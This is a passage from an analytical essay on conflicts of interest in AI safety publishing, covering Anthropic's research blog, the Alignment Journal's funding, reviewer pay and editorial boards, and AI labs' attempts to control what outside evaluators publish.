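At Anthropic, Olah continued his research on the inner workings of neural networks in a series called the Transformer Circuits Thread, a name that recalls Distill's *Circuits* thread. Anthropic publishes other safety research on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Posts from October and November 2025 include a study of how to get honest answers from models trained to be dishonest, and a way of building stronger simulated attacks to test safeguards. An invitation to apply for Anthropic's fellowship programme appears alongside the research, so the blog also helps the company recruit.

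These sites fail all four tests, but they don't mislead readers about it. Kent Anderson's main complaint about Distill was that a company's journal should carry the company's name, and Anthropic's blog does.

The drawback is that no outsider can reject a paper. Anthropic's researchers may criticise one another's drafts severely, but readers can't check this. Olah's old objection that company blogs shut out collaborators from elsewhere also applies here. Anthropic can partly make up for this by releasing its materials. In one post, its researchers published an open-source copy of a model they had deliberately given a flaw, so that others could practise finding it. Outsiders who can run an experiment themselves may learn more about it than a reviewer who only reads the paper.

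Anthropic also asks for outside criticism of its Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company has worked on several reviews of these reports with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. This is more like an audit than peer review, because Anthropic chooses the reviewer and can publish the Risk Report whatever the reviewer thinks.

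### How the Alignment Journal gets its money

The Alignment Journal is not yet a legal entity. It is a project of Principles of Intelligence, which also runs a research fellowship and acts as the journal's fiscal sponsor, meaning that it receives grants on the journal's behalf. This is an improvement on Distill's "Working Group", because an identifiable organisation is responsible for the money.

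The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from many donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added some support, and NTT Research, part of the Japanese telecoms group NTT, gave help in kind. Jess Riedel, one of the journal's two managing editors, is a senior research scientist at NTT Research, so this help may consist partly of Riedel's working time, much as Google's salaries supported Distill. The conflict of interest is less serious because NTT has a much smaller presence in alignment research than Google had in machine learning.

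No AI lab is among the named funders. But the journal's announcement does not list the donors to the pooled fund, so readers can't tell whether any of them work at a lab or own shares in one.

Money matters more to the Alignment Journal than it did to Distill because the journal pays its reviewers. Before the launch, it planned to offer them roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One sample scheme had a base rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 more for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The managing editors thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for each paper. At that rate, the Distill Prize's $125,000 endowment would pay for reviews of about 40 papers.

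The journal's organisers acknowledged that the payments create another conflict of interest, because editors who judge the quality of a review could favour their friends. They had tried a cheaper version at an alignment conference in 2025, at about $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer follow-up questions. Some good reviewers can't accept the money, including most employees of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, so the journal planned to let them direct it to a charity.

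The journal's editors are unpaid, which is a risk because unpaid editing helped to burn out Distill's volunteers, but it has a head of operations and a software lead to take on some of the work. It has no plans for interactive articles, which its organisers thought would take a lot of effort for a modest benefit. They called Distill's post-mortem "well taken" and promised to discuss its lessons in a later post.

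Riedel has been wary of taking money from labs. When a reader asked what would happen if labs offered support to make certain research more prestigious, Riedel answered that the risk of bias, or of looking biased, outweighed the benefit. The journal would have to print a disclosure on every paper by the lab's employees and make sure the editor and reviewers were unbiased. Riedel thought the arrangement would be "still suspect" even with these precautions.

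Personal donations from current or former lab employees seemed more plausible to Riedel, who had not yet thought about them much. The Distill Prize had accepted such donations. The company can't attach conditions to the next payment when the money comes from an individual. But an employee with valuable shares in a lab has much the same interest in its reputation as the lab does, so the conflict of interest remains.

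Riedel doubted that the journal would ever have to depend on a biased funder, because many funders would want to support it if it became respected, and the question would not arise if it failed. This is too optimistic, because each submission sent to review costs money. A successful journal would therefore need more money every year, and being respected doesn't guarantee that enough will come from disinterested donors. Riedel's preference for a broad range of funders, like arXiv's, is sensible, but most of the journal's initial money apparently came from one fund.

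### Lab employees on the boards

Eight senior editors have authority over the journal's scholarly decisions. One of them usually recruits an action editor for each paper and then supervises, while the whole board hears appeals and settles contentious cases. Riedel and the other managing editor, Dan MacKinlay, manage operations and strategy and defer to the board on scholarly questions. At Distill, by contrast, the founders ran the journal, edited papers and wrote many of them.

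The senior editor who works at an AI lab is Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who leads a team at Google DeepMind. The journal also has seven advisers, who do not normally handle papers. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, is a mathematician on OpenAI's safety team. Two more, Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna, worked at Google DeepMind when the journal introduced them as advisers. Others are former lab employees, such as Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 Distill paper on social scientists while at OpenAI.

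An alignment journal could hardly do without editors from AI labs, because many of the field's experts work there. Having one lab employee, Van Roy, among eight senior editors is manageable, since the other seven can take over any paper Van Roy should not judge. But the journal needs a rule for when an editor must step aside. Before launch, its organisers listed the conflict-of-interest policy as undecided. When they later announced the boards, they explained who could hear complaints but did not include such a rule.

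A conflict of interest could arise if Van Roy were asked to supervise a paper by someone in another part of Google DeepMind, or one that criticises a competitor's model. Distill's rules left similar cases to the editor's own judgement. Riedel described disclosure and an unbiased editor as safeguards for lab money, and both would be just as useful in these cases.

Advisers can agree to act as ombudsmen and hear complaints against the senior and managing editors. Ombudsmen are meant to have no conflict of interest, so an adviser who works at a lab should not handle a complaint that the journal favoured that lab. The ombudsman's powers are unclear. Only the senior editors can remove a senior editor, so in a serious dispute they would be judging a fellow board member.

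The journal's subject matter gives labs less reason to interfere. A paper must make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Editors will reject benchmark papers without review, along with tests of a model's abilities that don't advance theory, so a lab could not use the journal to advertise its latest scores. But editors also want rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems. Such a study could embarrass the company that built the system, so how the journal handled it would test its independence better than how it handled a theorem about decision-making.

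Authors must post their paper on a public preprint server before they submit it. A biased editor could therefore reject a critical paper but could not keep it from readers.

The Alignment Journal also lists papers under review on its home page and invites researchers to volunteer as reviewers. A recent version of the page listed four papers, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. Because the list is public, outsiders can notice when a paper goes to review and is never published, which was usually impossible with Distill. But the journal plans to reveal less about the reviews than Distill, which published the reviews themselves. It will publish a reviewer's summary with each accepted paper and normally name the reviewers, but discussion between reviewers and authors will stay private by default.

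No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure whether lab money or staff changes which papers an AI journal accepts. The public list could eventually help researchers study this by comparing how often the journal publishes reviewed papers by lab employees and by other authors, although a gap might only reflect differences in quality.

### What labs have asked of outside evaluators

Labs have much more power over outside evaluators, the organisations that test the labs' models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. An evaluator may need access to confidential systems, which only the lab can give. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

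In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take trade secrets to rivals. The proposed precautions included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and forbidding evaluators placed at one lab from working at another at the same time.

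These fears are reasonable, but a third person told Reuters that the information a lab most wants to protect can also be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risks. This can lead to arguments and redactions. Even a lab honestly trying to protect a secret could remove the evidence for an important finding from a report.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after Amodei's promise. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

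Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

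Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have had a side in the negotiations, but the replies confirm part of what they said. Even a temporary right to approve a report is editorial control. OpenAI's arrangement is better for readers because they at least learn that something substantial is missing, though a small cut can also change a conclusion. Reuters also saw a contract, already in use at some labs, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, so labs can accept less strict control.

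Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

A lab has less leverage over a journal than over an evaluator under contract, because a journal receives a finished manuscript and doesn't need access to the lab's computers. The Reuters findings show that labs can have a motive and a means to control what others publish about them, but they are not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has interfered with a journal.

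A lab can influence what a journal publishes more easily before an editor is involved. It can stop its employees from submitting a paper, or tell them to leave out a result, and the journal may never know. Even a strict conflict-of-interest policy would not reveal this, because it applies only to what the journal receives.

### Passing money through an intermediary

Anthropic has acknowledged the problem with paying its own evaluators. It hired the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside the lab, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic described pooled or government funding as a better arrangement in the same announcement. In October Anthropic added that evaluators should not hold shares in the lab they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fee, but any contractor that hopes for more work has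 a reason to please its client.

OpenAI has funded alignment research through a government intermediary by giving a grant to the Alignment Project, a funding programme of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The project is not a venue, but a lab could support a journal in a similar way, by giving money to a separate body that would decide whether the journal deserved a grant.

This works best if the intermediary chooses the recipients itself and has many donors. Editors would then have little reason to please any one lab. If most of the money came from a single company, the intermediary might avoid grants that the company disliked for fear of losing its support. Even if every AI lab paid into a common fund, the Alignment Journal would still have to deal with its editors' employment. Van Roy, for example, works for Google DeepMind, so the journal would need a rule for papers by his colleagues.
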